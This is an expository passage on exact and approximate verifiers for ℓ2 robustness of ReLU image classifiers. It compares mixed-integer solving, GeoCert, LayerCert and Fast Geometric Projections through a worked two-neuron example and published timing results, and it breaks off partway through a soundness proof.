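# Precision and speed of approximate and complete verifiers for the ℓ2 robustness of neural networks

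## Local robustness and the answers a verifier can give

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists for a given input and size of change. An attack searches for an adversarial example, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

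Verifiers differ in how much they can prove and how long they take, and much depends on the norm used to measure changes to the input. Most of the literature has used the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. For the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean distance, *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) reported that exact tools often failed on networks of a few hundred neurons, while fast approximate tools left some robust inputs unproved. The paper's own method was reportedly orders of magnitude faster than the exact tools and still settled nearly every case it finished within the time limit. To judge whether such gaps come from the ℓ2 problem itself or from the tools available at the time, we first need to know what a verifier's answers mean.

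### Margin and radius

A ReLU network is a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to every coordinate. Each coordinate is a neuron, which is active when its value before the ReLU is positive. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class.

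A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε the same class as x. These x′ make up the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, whereas the ℓ∞ box contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If the network classifies x correctly, it is locally robust there when the margin over each rival stays positive on the whole ball, counting a tie as a failure. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, therefore treats verification as minimisation, in which the verifier finds the smallest margin on the ball for each rival and checks its sign. A ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations.

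The robustness radius is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) call it the "pointwise robustness" in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call it the "minimum adversarial distortion" in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The network is robust at every ε below the radius and at none above it. A program that decides whether the network is robust at a given ε can therefore find the radius by binary search, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, and ten answers shrink the interval known to contain the radius about a thousandfold.

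Pixel values in an image must lie between 0 and 1, so an input outside that range is not a valid adversarial example. A verifier that ignores this limit checks more inputs than it has to. Any radius it certifies is still correct but may be smaller than the largest radius at which the network is robust.

### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. Class A has the score 1 + ReLU(x₂) and class B the score ReLU(x₁), so the margin of A over B is

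m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

At the input (0.6, 0.5) the margin is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the network answers A.

An activation region is a set of inputs on which the same neurons are active. Inside a region, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the network is linear there. In this network, the first neuron switches at the vertical axis and the second at the horizontal axis, so the regions are the quadrants of the plane.

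In the upper right quadrant, both neurons are active and m = 1 − x₁ + x₂, so the margin is zero on the line x₂ = x₁ − 1, which rises to the right from (1, 0) at 45 degrees. In the lower right quadrant, only the first neuron is active and m = 1 − x₁, so the margin is zero on the vertical line down from (1, 0). In the upper left quadrant m = 1 + x₂, and in the lower left m = 1. Both are positive, so the network never predicts class B there. The decision boundary is a single line that bends at (1, 0), and the network assigns every point to the right of it to class B.

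The shortest path from (0.6, 0.5) to the sloping part is perpendicular to it. It goes 0.45 to the right and 0.45 down to (1.05, 0.05), a distance of √(0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.636. That point lies in the upper right quadrant, where the formula for the slope holds. The nearest point on the vertical part is the corner (1, 0), at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.640. The sloping part is slightly closer, so the true robustness radius is 0.9/√2.

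The input lies 0.5 above the horizontal axis and 0.6 to the right of the vertical axis. For ε below 0.5, the ball stays inside one quadrant and both neurons keep their state, so the verifier only has to check one linear function. Just below the true radius, the ball reaches into three quadrants. Both neurons are then what Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, meaning that each neuron's bounds over the set being examined allow both signs.

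Larger networks have the same structure in more dimensions. Jordan and colleagues prove that the activation regions of a ReLU network are convex polytopes that meet face to face, and that, barring coincidences among the weights, crossing from one region to its neighbour flips exactly one neuron. The number of regions grows with the size of the network. A network with 60 hidden neurons can have up to 2⁶⁰ on–off patterns, roughly 10¹⁸, but only the regions that the ball touches affect the verdict.

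### Ball and box

The ball of radius ε fits inside the box of half-width ε and touches it at the middle of each face. A corner of the box differs from the centre by ε in all n coordinates, so its distance from the centre is √(n·ε²) = √n·ε. This is about 1.41ε in the plane and 28ε for a 28 × 28 pixel image, where n = 784. The ball fills about 79% of the box in two dimensions and less than one part in 10⁸⁰⁰ of it in 784 dimensions.

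A proof of robustness for the ℓ∞ box of half-width ε also covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, but a proof for the ball covers only the box of half-width ε/√n, where n is the input dimension. The robustness radii r₂ in ℓ2 and r∞ in ℓ∞ therefore satisfy r∞ ≤ r₂ ≤ √n·r∞.

The example is at the upper end of that range. Moving both coordinates by 0.45 reaches the boundary at (1.05, 0.05), and no smaller box touches it, so r∞ = 0.45 and r₂ = √2 × 0.45. The nearest boundary point lies in the direction of a corner of the box, which is the worst case for proving something about the ball by using the box.

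The conversion also shows that values of ε can't be compared directly when the norms differ. Fromherz and colleagues tested handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25. Within that distance, an attacker can change one pixel by a quarter of the full range from black to white, or all 784 pixels by about 0.009 each, which is about two grey levels out of 255. Tjeng and colleagues tested digits of the same size at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.8.

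### Robust, not robust, unknown, out of time

In formal logic, as Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recall, a sound method proves only true statements and a complete method can prove all of them. Applied to robustness, a sound verifier never declares a non-robust input robust. A complete verifier is sound and also decides every case if given unlimited time. An approximate verifier is sound too, but it may answer "unknown" however long it runs. (Li and colleagues also admit probabilistic verifiers, which may wrongly certify a non-robust input with some small fixed probability such as 0.1%. A sound verifier in the strict sense has no such allowance.)

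Most approximate verifiers replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the margin is positive everywhere on the larger set, it is also positive on the exact set, which proves robustness. If the margin is negative at some point of the larger set, the verifier answers "unknown", because the network may never produce that point.

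A crude approximate verifier of this kind checks the enclosing box instead of the ball. At ε = 0.5, the smallest margin of the two-neuron network on the ball is 0.9 − 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.19, so the input is robust. But the box of half-width 0.5 has a corner at (1.1, 0), where the margin is −0.1. Because this corner lies outside the ball, its negative margin doesn't show whether the input is robust in ℓ2, and the verifier should answer "unknown".

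Precision measures how much of the true robustness a verifier proves. One measure is the certified radius divided by the true radius. In the example, the box check certifies a radius of 0.45 out of 0.636, a precision of 71%. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the inverse ratio, so a ratio of 2 there means a precision of one half. Another measure is the share of robust inputs that the verifier certifies at a fixed ε. The two measures can differ greatly. In the example, the box check scores 100% by the second measure at ε = 0.4 and 0% at ε = 0.5, although its certified radius is the same. A reported share of certified inputs therefore depends on the choice of ε as well as on the verifier.

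Tjeng and colleagues, who built a complete verifier, note that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries. It still has an advantage in principle, because more time brings more answers, which need not happen with an approximate verifier. Fromherz and colleagues tested that solver for ℓ2 robustness on eight networks, using 100 test images per network and a limit of 120 seconds per image. On the smallest network, which had three layers of 20 neurons, it proved 58 images robust, found 9 not robust and ran out of time on 33. On each of the other seven networks, it ran out of time on all 100 images.

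Papers usually summarise such runs as verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at the given ε. Local robustness requires only that the prediction stay the same around an input, so a network can be robust on an input it misclassifies. The 58 proofs on the small network gave a verified accuracy of 0.54, because four of those images were misclassified. The gap was larger in the same experiments for a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The projection method of Fromherz and colleagues proved 86 of 100 images robust at ε = 0.1, but the verified accuracy was 0.27.

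An attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. This attack upper bound is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. It can't be lower than the true robust accuracy, because the attack only rules out inputs that are not robust. Verified accuracy is a lower bound, because it only counts inputs that are correctly classified and proved robust. The gap between the two bounds is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly but that have neither been proved robust nor been shown to have an adversarial example.

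A gap between the verifier's lower bound and the attack's upper bound can come from a weak verifier or a weak attack. On the small network, the complete solver gave a lower bound of 0.54, and the upper bound was 0.84. The projection method reached 0.82 on the same images, so the true value lies between 0.82 and 0.84, and most of the 30-point gap was due to the solver's time limit. On the CIFAR-10 network, both bounds were 0.27, so that figure is exact for those 100 images. Tjeng and colleagues closed the gap on a larger scale, though for ℓ∞ robustness. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and proved that the rest were robust.

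### Which hardness results hold in which norm

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect exact verification to be slow, but its theorems are for specific norms, which later papers sometimes fail to mention.

The oldest result is for the ℓ∞ setting, where the allowed inputs form a box. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the early exact solver Reluplex, showed that exact verification is NP-complete in this setting, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) states that local robustness in the ℓ∞ box is coNP-complete. The two results match, because the problem is in coNP when the question is whether all inputs keep their class and in NP when it is whether some input loses it.

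Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified ℓ1 radius within a factor (1 − o(1))·ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The theorem is asymptotic, but for scale, ln n is about 9 at 10,000 neurons. Li and colleagues cite the theorem and repeat its consequence, that no efficient verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of the true radius, but they don't name a norm, although the theorem covers only ℓ1.

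Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) give a separate hardness proof for the ℓ2 ball in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph with positive or negative integer edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. They then build a network with one hidden layer that computes the sum of wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Setting the coordinates of one group to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the output equal to the total weight of the edges between the groups. The output is positive for some input exactly when a split with positive total weight exists.

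A scaling argument extends the hardness result from the box to other input sets. Halving every input coordinate halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Shifting the biases moves the origin to any chosen point. Verification is therefore coNP-hard on every set that contains a small ball, including the ℓ2 ball, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The instances used to show this are artificial, because the output at the centre is exactly at the threshold.

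Wurm reduces ℓ1 robustness to ℓ2 robustness of a somewhat larger network by adding ReLU layers in front of the original one. These layers leave the ℓ1 ball unchanged and map the rest of the surrounding ℓ2 ball onto it. Wurm writes that the ℓ∞ case is analogous. The proof that robustness lies in coNP does not carry over to ℓ2, because it needs linear constraints and the Euclidean ball introduces a quadratic one. This gap in the proof is not evidence that ℓ2 is harder than ℓ∞.

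All of these theorems concern worst-case networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the hardness in general when the input region is a box. The construction encodes a logical formula in a network with one hidden layer so that the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" grows in proportion to the number of clauses. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ on every weight and bias then almost never changes the right answer, so a verifier that was fast on average over the noise would give a fast randomised algorithm for NP-hard problems. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

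Trained networks vary greatly in how hard they are to verify. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues handled some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those neurons were provably stable over the box and needed no case distinction. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the solver's running time is very sensitive to how a network was trained. The solver was fast on networks trained against a linear-programming bound on the worst-case loss and much slower on normally trained networks.

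## Exact verification and the cost of solving for a Euclidean ball

A complete verifier must account for every activation region that the ball touches, but it need not visit them one at a time. Tjeng and colleagues write the whole network as a mixed-integer program and solve it with a commercial solver. A mixed-integer program minimises a quantity under constraints and restricts some of its variables to whole numbers. Here those variables indicate which neurons are active.

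### A binary variable for each unstable neuron

Let z be a neuron's value before the ReLU and y = max(z, 0) its value afterwards. The verifier first computes bounds l ≤ z ≤ u that hold for every allowed input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. It needs an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

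- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then means z cannot be positive. If a = 1, the inequality containing l becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and y ≥ 0 means z cannot be negative. The two values of a therefore give the two linear pieces of the ReLU.

The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then describe a triangle, with the ReLU as its two lower sides and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) on top. This relaxed program is convex and much easier to solve. Its minimum is never above the true minimum, because it still allows everything the network can do. If any a is fractional in the solution, the solver splits the problem into a case with a = 0 and a case with a = 1, and relaxes only the remaining variables. It drops a case if the relaxed minimum is no lower than the value of a solution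 it already has.

In the two-neuron example, the margin is 1 − y₁ + y₂ and the input is (0.6, 0.5). To find the robustness radius, the solver minimises the squared distance (x₁ − 0.6)² + (x₂ − 0.5)² subject to 1 − y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0. Suppose an attack has already found an adversarial example at distance 0.65, so the solver can search only within that distance. Then x₁ lies between −0.05 and 1.25 and x₂ between −0.15 and 1.15, so both neurons are unstable. With both binary variables relaxed, the smallest distance is 0.631, slightly below the true radius. Setting a₁ = 0 makes y₁ zero and the margin at least 1, so that case has no solution. Setting a₁ = 1 makes y₁ equal to x₁ and raises the minimum to 0.636, at the point (1.05, 0.05). At that point, the second neuron's values match those of the real network, so 0.636 is the exact radius. The solver solved three convex programs and did not need to split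 on the second neuron.

At worst, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time followed the number of unstable neurons much more closely than the size of the network. They compared two convolutional networks with the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, on ℓ∞ robustness at ε = 0.1. One, trained against a linear-programming bound, had 121 unstable neurons per image on average and took 3.5 seconds. The other, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs, of which 298 were unstable, took 312 seconds.

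The bounds l and u determine how many neurons count as unstable, so solving time depends heavily on them. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, every neuron needed a binary variable, and the average time for the final search rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. Computing tight bounds also takes time. The verifier first tries interval arithmetic, which adds up the extreme values of each neuron's inputs, and solves linear programs only for neurons that this leaves undecided. On the network that took 3.5 seconds, this preparation accounted for 3.44 seconds.

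A complete verifier with a time limit can prove less than an approximate one. On the network with 500 ReLUs, the mixed-integer solver reached its 20-minute limit on 372 test images that an approximate verifier certified. The approximate verifier was based on a semidefinite relaxation, which its developers had also used to train the network.

### What changes for a ball

The constraints that describe the network are the same in every norm. The norm enters through the distance. To find the ℓ∞ radius, the solver minimises a single new variable e subject to −e ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ e for every pixel j. Everything in this program is linear apart from the binary variables, so each relaxed case is a linear program. For ℓ2, the solver minimises

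Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)².

This needs no new variable, but it makes the objective quadratic, so each relaxed case becomes a quadratic program with linear constraints. Jordan and colleagues note that linear programs and quadratic programs of this kind can both be solved in polynomial time. Moving from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 therefore makes each solve slower, but still polynomial-time.

Checking a fixed ε for a box takes two linear inequalities per pixel. A ball requires the quadratic constraint Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² ≤ ε², but the fixed-ε formulation of Tjeng and colleagues covers only sets made up of polytopes. They handle ℓ2 by minimising the distance and comparing the result with ε.

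The ball also weakens the preparatory bounds. Interval arithmetic treats a neuron's inputs as independent, which is correct for the pixels in a box. In a ball, a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives x₁ and x₂ the same ranges for the ball as for the box, so it puts the smallest margin at −0.1, the value for the box, instead of 0.19. Fromherz and colleagues cite this loss and the quadratic objective as the reasons ℓ2 is particularly challenging for verifiers built on constraint solving.

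Tjeng and colleagues measured the time to find exact radii on small, normally trained MNIST networks. They used the first 100 test images, excluding those the network misclassified, and ran the solver on a single thread with no time limit. Fromherz and colleagues report that each ℓ2 solve took between 100 and 1,000 seconds on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and that the method did better on ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

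Another family of complete verifiers uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic. Reluplex and its successor Marabou apply this approach to ReLU networks. Tjeng and colleagues found their own solver two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, but compared them only for ℓ∞. Jordan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the SMT approach worked only for ℓ∞. Fromherz and colleagues reported in 2021 that ℓ2 was not supported by Reluplex, Marabou or the complete mode of ERAN, which falls back on a constraint solver when its approximate analysis fails. Users could still have checked the box enclosing the ℓ2 ball, but the tool would then have been only an approximate verifier for ℓ2.

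### GeoCert and the nearest facet

GeoCert, the method of Jordan and colleagues, searches the input space outwards from x instead of splitting on neurons. It relies on the activation regions forming a polyhedral complex, which means that neighbouring regions meet along whole faces. Two rectangles of different heights placed side by side do not form one, because the side of the shorter rectangle covers only part of the side of the taller one.

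This property limits the number of convex pieces in the boundary. In a polyhedral complex, that number is at most the total number of inequalities that define the polytopes. Jordan and colleagues show that the boundary of an arbitrary union of k polytopes in n dimensions can have on the order of kⁿ⁻¹ pieces, even when each polytope is defined by only two inequalities. The set of inputs that receive the same class as x is a polyhedral complex, and it remains one when the search is limited to valid pixel values.

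A facet is a face with one dimension less than its region, such as an edge of a polygon. Some facets separate two activation regions, and others lie on the decision boundary. The algorithm keeps a list of facets, sorted by distance from x, and runs as follows:

1. Find the region that contains x, compute the distance from x to each of its facets, and put the facets on the list.
2. Take the nearest facet off the list.
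3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance as the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise, open the region on the other side unless it is already open, add its facets to the list with their distances, and go back to step 2.

The distance from x to a facet is the length of the shortest step v from x to a point on the facet. Under ℓ2, GeoCert computes this distance by minimising Σᵢ vᵢ² subject to the region's linear inequalities, with the facet's own inequality made an equality. This is a quadratic program with one variable per pixel and up to one constraint per neuron. Under ℓ∞, the same task is a linear program.

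In the two-neuron network, the search starts in the upper right quadrant, which has three facets: the horizontal axis at distance 0.5, the vertical axis at 0.6 and the sloping part of the decision boundary at 0.636. GeoCert takes the horizontal axis first and opens the lower right quadrant. This adds two facets to the list: the vertical part of the decision boundary, at 0.640, and the lower half of the vertical axis, whose nearest point is the origin, at 0.781. GeoCert next takes the upper half of the vertical axis, at 0.6, and opens the upper left quadrant. This quadrant has no decision facet and adds only the left half of the horizontal axis, also at 0.781. The sloping decision facet is now the nearest on the list, so GeoCert returns 0.636 without opening the lower left quadrant.

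Stopping there is safe. A straight line from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary crosses only facets that are closer to x than that point is. GeoCert therefore takes those facets off the list first and opens the regions behind them, which puts the nearest decision facet on the list before any decision facet further away can reach the top.

The distances also give a lower bound on the radius before the search ends. Once GeoCert has taken the facet at 0.5 off the list, the radius is at least 0.5, and one step later it is at least 0.6. Jordan and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of running the mixed-integer method, which tests one ε after another and can't reuse earlier work. The contrast applies to that procedure more than to the mixed-integer encoding, because a solver that minimises the distance directly also has a proven lower bound throughout the search. Tjeng and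 colleagues point out that one can stop such a solver early and keep its bound.

If GeoCert orders its search by distance alone, it must search every region that comes closer to x than the decision boundary does, and each region may have as many facets as the network has neurons. Jordan and colleagues reduce this work by limiting the search to the distance of the nearest adversarial example found so far. A quick calculation then rules out many facets without a quadratic program. They also change the order of the list by using a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change with distance. The decision boundary is at least m(y)/L away from a point y with margin m(y), so GeoCert can sort facets by the smallest value of ‖y − x‖ + m(y)/L on each facet. On the decision boundary the margin is zero, so this value is the distance from x.

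In the example, L = √2. In the new order, the horizontal axis moves from 0.5 to 0.640 and the upper half of the vertical axis moves from 0.6 to 1.49. The sloping decision facet stays at 0.636, so it comes first, and GeoCert finishes after opening a single region. The reordering works especially well here because √2 is the exact slope of the margin around the input. In a larger network, L is usually an overestimate, which makes the reordering weaker.

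### Measured times for exact radii

Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with the mixed-integer method and with Fast-Lip, an approximate verifier by Weng and colleagues that bounds the Lipschitz constant. They used two small networks that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. One had three hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, and the other had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Training penalised large weights in a way that pushed many of them to zero. The figures are averages over 128 random validation images, and the methods ran without a time limit.

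| Hidden neurons | Norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | Fast-Lip time | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.010 s | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 70 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 0.010 s | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.007 s | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 40 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 0.013 s | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

On these two networks, both exact methods took between 3.7 and 8.5 times as long for ℓ2 as for ℓ∞. The approximate verifier took about the same time in both norms and was at least 400 times faster than either exact method for ℓ2. It was also more precise for ℓ2, with an average certified radius about 82% of the exact one, compared with 71% for ℓ∞.

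GeoCert took longer on the 40-neuron network than on the 70-neuron one, by a factor of about 3.1 for ℓ∞ and 4.6 for ℓ2, so the number of neurons alone does not predict its running time.

Exact radii also show how much an attack can overestimate the robust radius. On MNIST images, the nearest adversarial examples that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer than those from the widely used Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, so taking the attack's distances as the radius would have overstated it by almost half.

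Neither exact method finished within five minutes per image on a slightly larger network, which had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and again only two classes. Jordan and colleagues therefore compared the ℓ2 radii proved by then. On the five randomly chosen images they list, GeoCert's bound was between 3% and 28% above Fast-Lip's and always above the mixed-integer method's. Some of GeoCert's lead over the mixed-integer method arises because the latter tested only the values 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The mixed-integer results were all exactly 1.0 or 2.0, and for an image where GeoCert proved 2.251, that method could not have reported anything between 2 and 4.

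Which of the two exact methods was faster depended on the task. In the comparison above, the mixed-integer method was faster in all four rows. On the smallest ten-class network tested by Fromherz and colleagues, at ε = 0.25, GeoCert settled 91 of 100 images with a median time of 11 seconds, while the mixed-integer method settled 67 with a median of 97 seconds. Several differences between the experiments favour GeoCert in the second one. GeoCert searches outwards from x and can stop at 0.25, far short of the radii of about 1.6 in the table, so it opens far fewer regions. The mixed-integer method benefits from sparse weights. In the ℓ∞ tests of Tjeng and colleagues, setting 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights of one network to zero cut timeouts from 16% to 3% and hardly changed the test error.

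### Searching layer by layer

GeoCert repeats some of its work. In the two-neuron example, it computed the distance to the lower left quadrant twice, once from each neighbouring quadrant. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, which removes such repetition.

LayerCert uses the order of the layers. The neurons of the first hidden layer cut the whole input space along hyperplanes. Within each cell, the second layer is linear in the input, so its neurons cut the cell along further hyperplanes, and so on through the network. The regions therefore form a hierarchy, with each region of one layer inside a region of the layer before.

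LayerCert searches this hierarchy using a list of regions sorted by distance from x. A region on the list may fix the on–off states of only the first one or two layers. When such a region reaches the top of the list, LayerCert adds its subregion nearest to x, in which the next layer's states are also fixed. It also adds the region's neighbours that differ in the state of one neuron in the current layer. LayerCert computes the distance to a decision boundary inside a region only when the region fixes the states of all layers.

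For a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert may have to consider 60 facets for each full region it opens, with up to 60 constraints in each quadratic program. LayerCert considers at most 20 neighbours at each level, and its programs have about 20 constraints at the first level, 40 at the second and 60 at the third. All full regions inside one first-layer cell share the work done for that cell. Lim and colleagues prove that when both methods sort by the same convex distance, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, each program LayerCert solves corresponds to a different program that GeoCert solves, which has all the same constraints and possibly more. The proof assumes that no region lies at exactly the same distance as the nearest adversarial example, and it doesn't establish how large the saving is.

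The hierarchy also lets LayerCert use an approximate verifier to narrow the search. If interval arithmetic shows that a first-layer cell contains no decision boundary within the current search distance, LayerCert discards the cell and everything inside it. LayerCert can also restrict the whole search by using a linear lower bound on the margin to find a half-space that contains any decision boundary within the search distance. It can then start from the nearest point of that half-space and ignore the facets outside it.

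In their main experiments, Lim and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distance on 12 networks that separated ones from sevens, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. They ran 100 images per network with a limit of 30 minutes per image, and used the same solvers and a single processor core for all methods. On every network, the fastest method was a version of LayerCert that used approximate bounds. The version with both kinds of bound also solved the fewest convex programs on every network except one with three layers of 50 neurons (150 in total), where all the methods ran out of time. Fromherz and colleagues put LayerCert's gain over GeoCert at up to one order of magnitude.

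### The number of cases and the price of each

The running time of all these methods is roughly the number of convex programs they solve multiplied by the time each program takes. The number of programs depends on how many regions the search opens or how many settings of the binary variables the solver must examine. Stable neurons, sparse weights and the layered search all reduce this number.

The norm directly determines how much computation each program takes, because the program is linear for ℓ∞ and quadratic for ℓ2. It affects the number of cases only indirectly, because the weights alone fix the activation regions and the norm determines which of them the perturbation can reach. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is unstable on an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x if |w·x + b| is less than ε times the Euclidean length of w, and on the corresponding ℓ∞ box if it is less than ε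 times the sum of the absolute weights. The sum is never smaller than the length, so at the same ε the box makes at least as many first-layer neurons unstable as the ball. In practice, researchers choose much larger values of ε for ℓ2, which can make more of these neurons unstable on the ball than on the box.

This makes it hard to tell how much of a measured slowdown comes from the time per solve. Fromherz and colleagues ran GeoCert in both norms on their smallest network and got a median time of 11 seconds for ℓ2 at ε = 0.25 and 0.36 seconds for ℓ∞ at ε = 0.01, a factor of 30. They chose 0.01 to give the ℓ∞ box roughly the same volume as the ℓ2 ball, but equal volume would require a half-width of about 0.018. GeoCert also found nine non-robust images in the ball and only five in the box, although nine ℓ2 runs timed out. The box was therefore the easier test, and the factor of 30 overstates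 the effect of the norm. The factors of 3.7 to 8.5 for exact radii are a better guide because both searches run until they reach the decision boundary, but they still combine the time per solve with the number of regions searched.

Much of the computation goes into finding where each facet ends. In the lower right quadrant of the two-neuron example, the decision boundary lies on the line x₁ = 1, which is only 0.4 from the input. But the nearest point on that line is (1, 0.5), where the network still predicts class A. The facet begins at (1, 0), so the quadratic program gives the correct distance of 0.640. The distance to the full line can be computed without a solver as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where w and b now describe the line.

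## Searching activation regions by projection

Fast Geometric Projections (FGP), the algorithm of Fromherz and colleagues, computes every distance with this formula and never calls a solver. Like GeoCert, it searches outwards from x through the activation regions. GeoCert computes the distance to a facet, while FGP computes the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains the facet. This makes each region quick to examine, but the hyperplane may be closer to x than the facet is, so FGP sometimes returns "unknown".

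### From an activation pattern to its hyperplanes

An activation pattern lists which neurons are active. For a fixed pattern, every ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the value of each neuron before its ReLU is a linear function w·x + b of the network's input. For a neuron in layer l, w is a row of the matrix

W_l D_{l−1} W_{l−1} … D₁ W₁,

where the W's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron of its layer and a 0 for every inactive one. Since w is the gradient of the neuron's value, FGP gets it by backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. It gets b by running the network forwards on an all-zero input while keeping the ones and zeros fixed. Neither step requires a point inside the region.

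The neuron switches on the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. The margin over each rival class is linear too, and setting it to zero gives one decision hyperplane per rival. A step v from x reaches a hyperplane if w·v = −(w·x + b). Because |w·v| is at most ‖w‖₂·‖v‖₂, the shortest such step has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ and runs along w. It ends at the projection of x:

p = x − (w·x + b)·w / ‖w‖₂².

For a network with 784 input pixels and 60 hidden neurons, FGP computes 60 dot products and 60 vector lengths to find the distances to all of a region's activation hyperplanes, once it has the region's gradients. GeoCert may have to solve 60 quadratic programs with 784 variables each.

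Given x and ε, FGP keeps a queue of patterns and runs as follows:

1. Put the activation pattern of x on the queue.
2. Take a pattern off the queue and compute its decision hyperplanes and activation hyperplanes.
3. If a decision hyperplane lies within ε of x, project x onto it and run the network on the projection p. If p has a different class or a tie, return "not robust" with p as the adversarial example. If p has the same class as x, return "unknown".
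4. For each neuron whose hyperplane lies within ε, flip that neuron's state and put the new pattern on the queue, unless it has been there before.
5. If the queue is empty, return "robust". Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the two-neuron example, x = (0.6, 0.5) lies in the upper right quadrant. It is 0.5 from the horizontal axis, 0.6 from the vertical axis, and 0.636 from the sloping decision line. All three distances exceed ε = 0.45, so the queue is empty after one region and FGP returns "robust".

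With ε = 0.55, FGP also searches the lower right quadrant, because the horizontal axis is within ε of the input. The decision line for that quadrant is 0.4 from the input, but the input's projection onto it, (1, 0.5), lies outside the quadrant and still has class A. FGP therefore returns "unknown", although the input is robust at this ε.

With ε = 0.7, FGP finds the sloping decision line in the first region. The classes tie at the input's projection onto that line, (1.05, 0.05), so FGP returns "not robust".

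### Why "robust" is sound

Fromherz and colleagues prove that FGP's two definite verdicts are always right. For "not robust", this follows immediately because FGP has run the real network on p and the classification changed.

To show that the answer "robust" is correct, suppose the ball contains a point q that the network classifies differently from x. The line segment from x to q lies in the ball. It passes through finitely many activation regions, each only once because the regions are convex. FGP opens the region that contains x. When the segment leaves an open region, it crosses the hyperplane of the neuron that switches, at a point within ε of x. The hyperplane is at most as far from x as that point is, so FGP puts the next region on the queue. If two neurons switch at the same point, both hyperplanes pass through it, and FGP reaches the next region by flipping one neuron and then the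 other.

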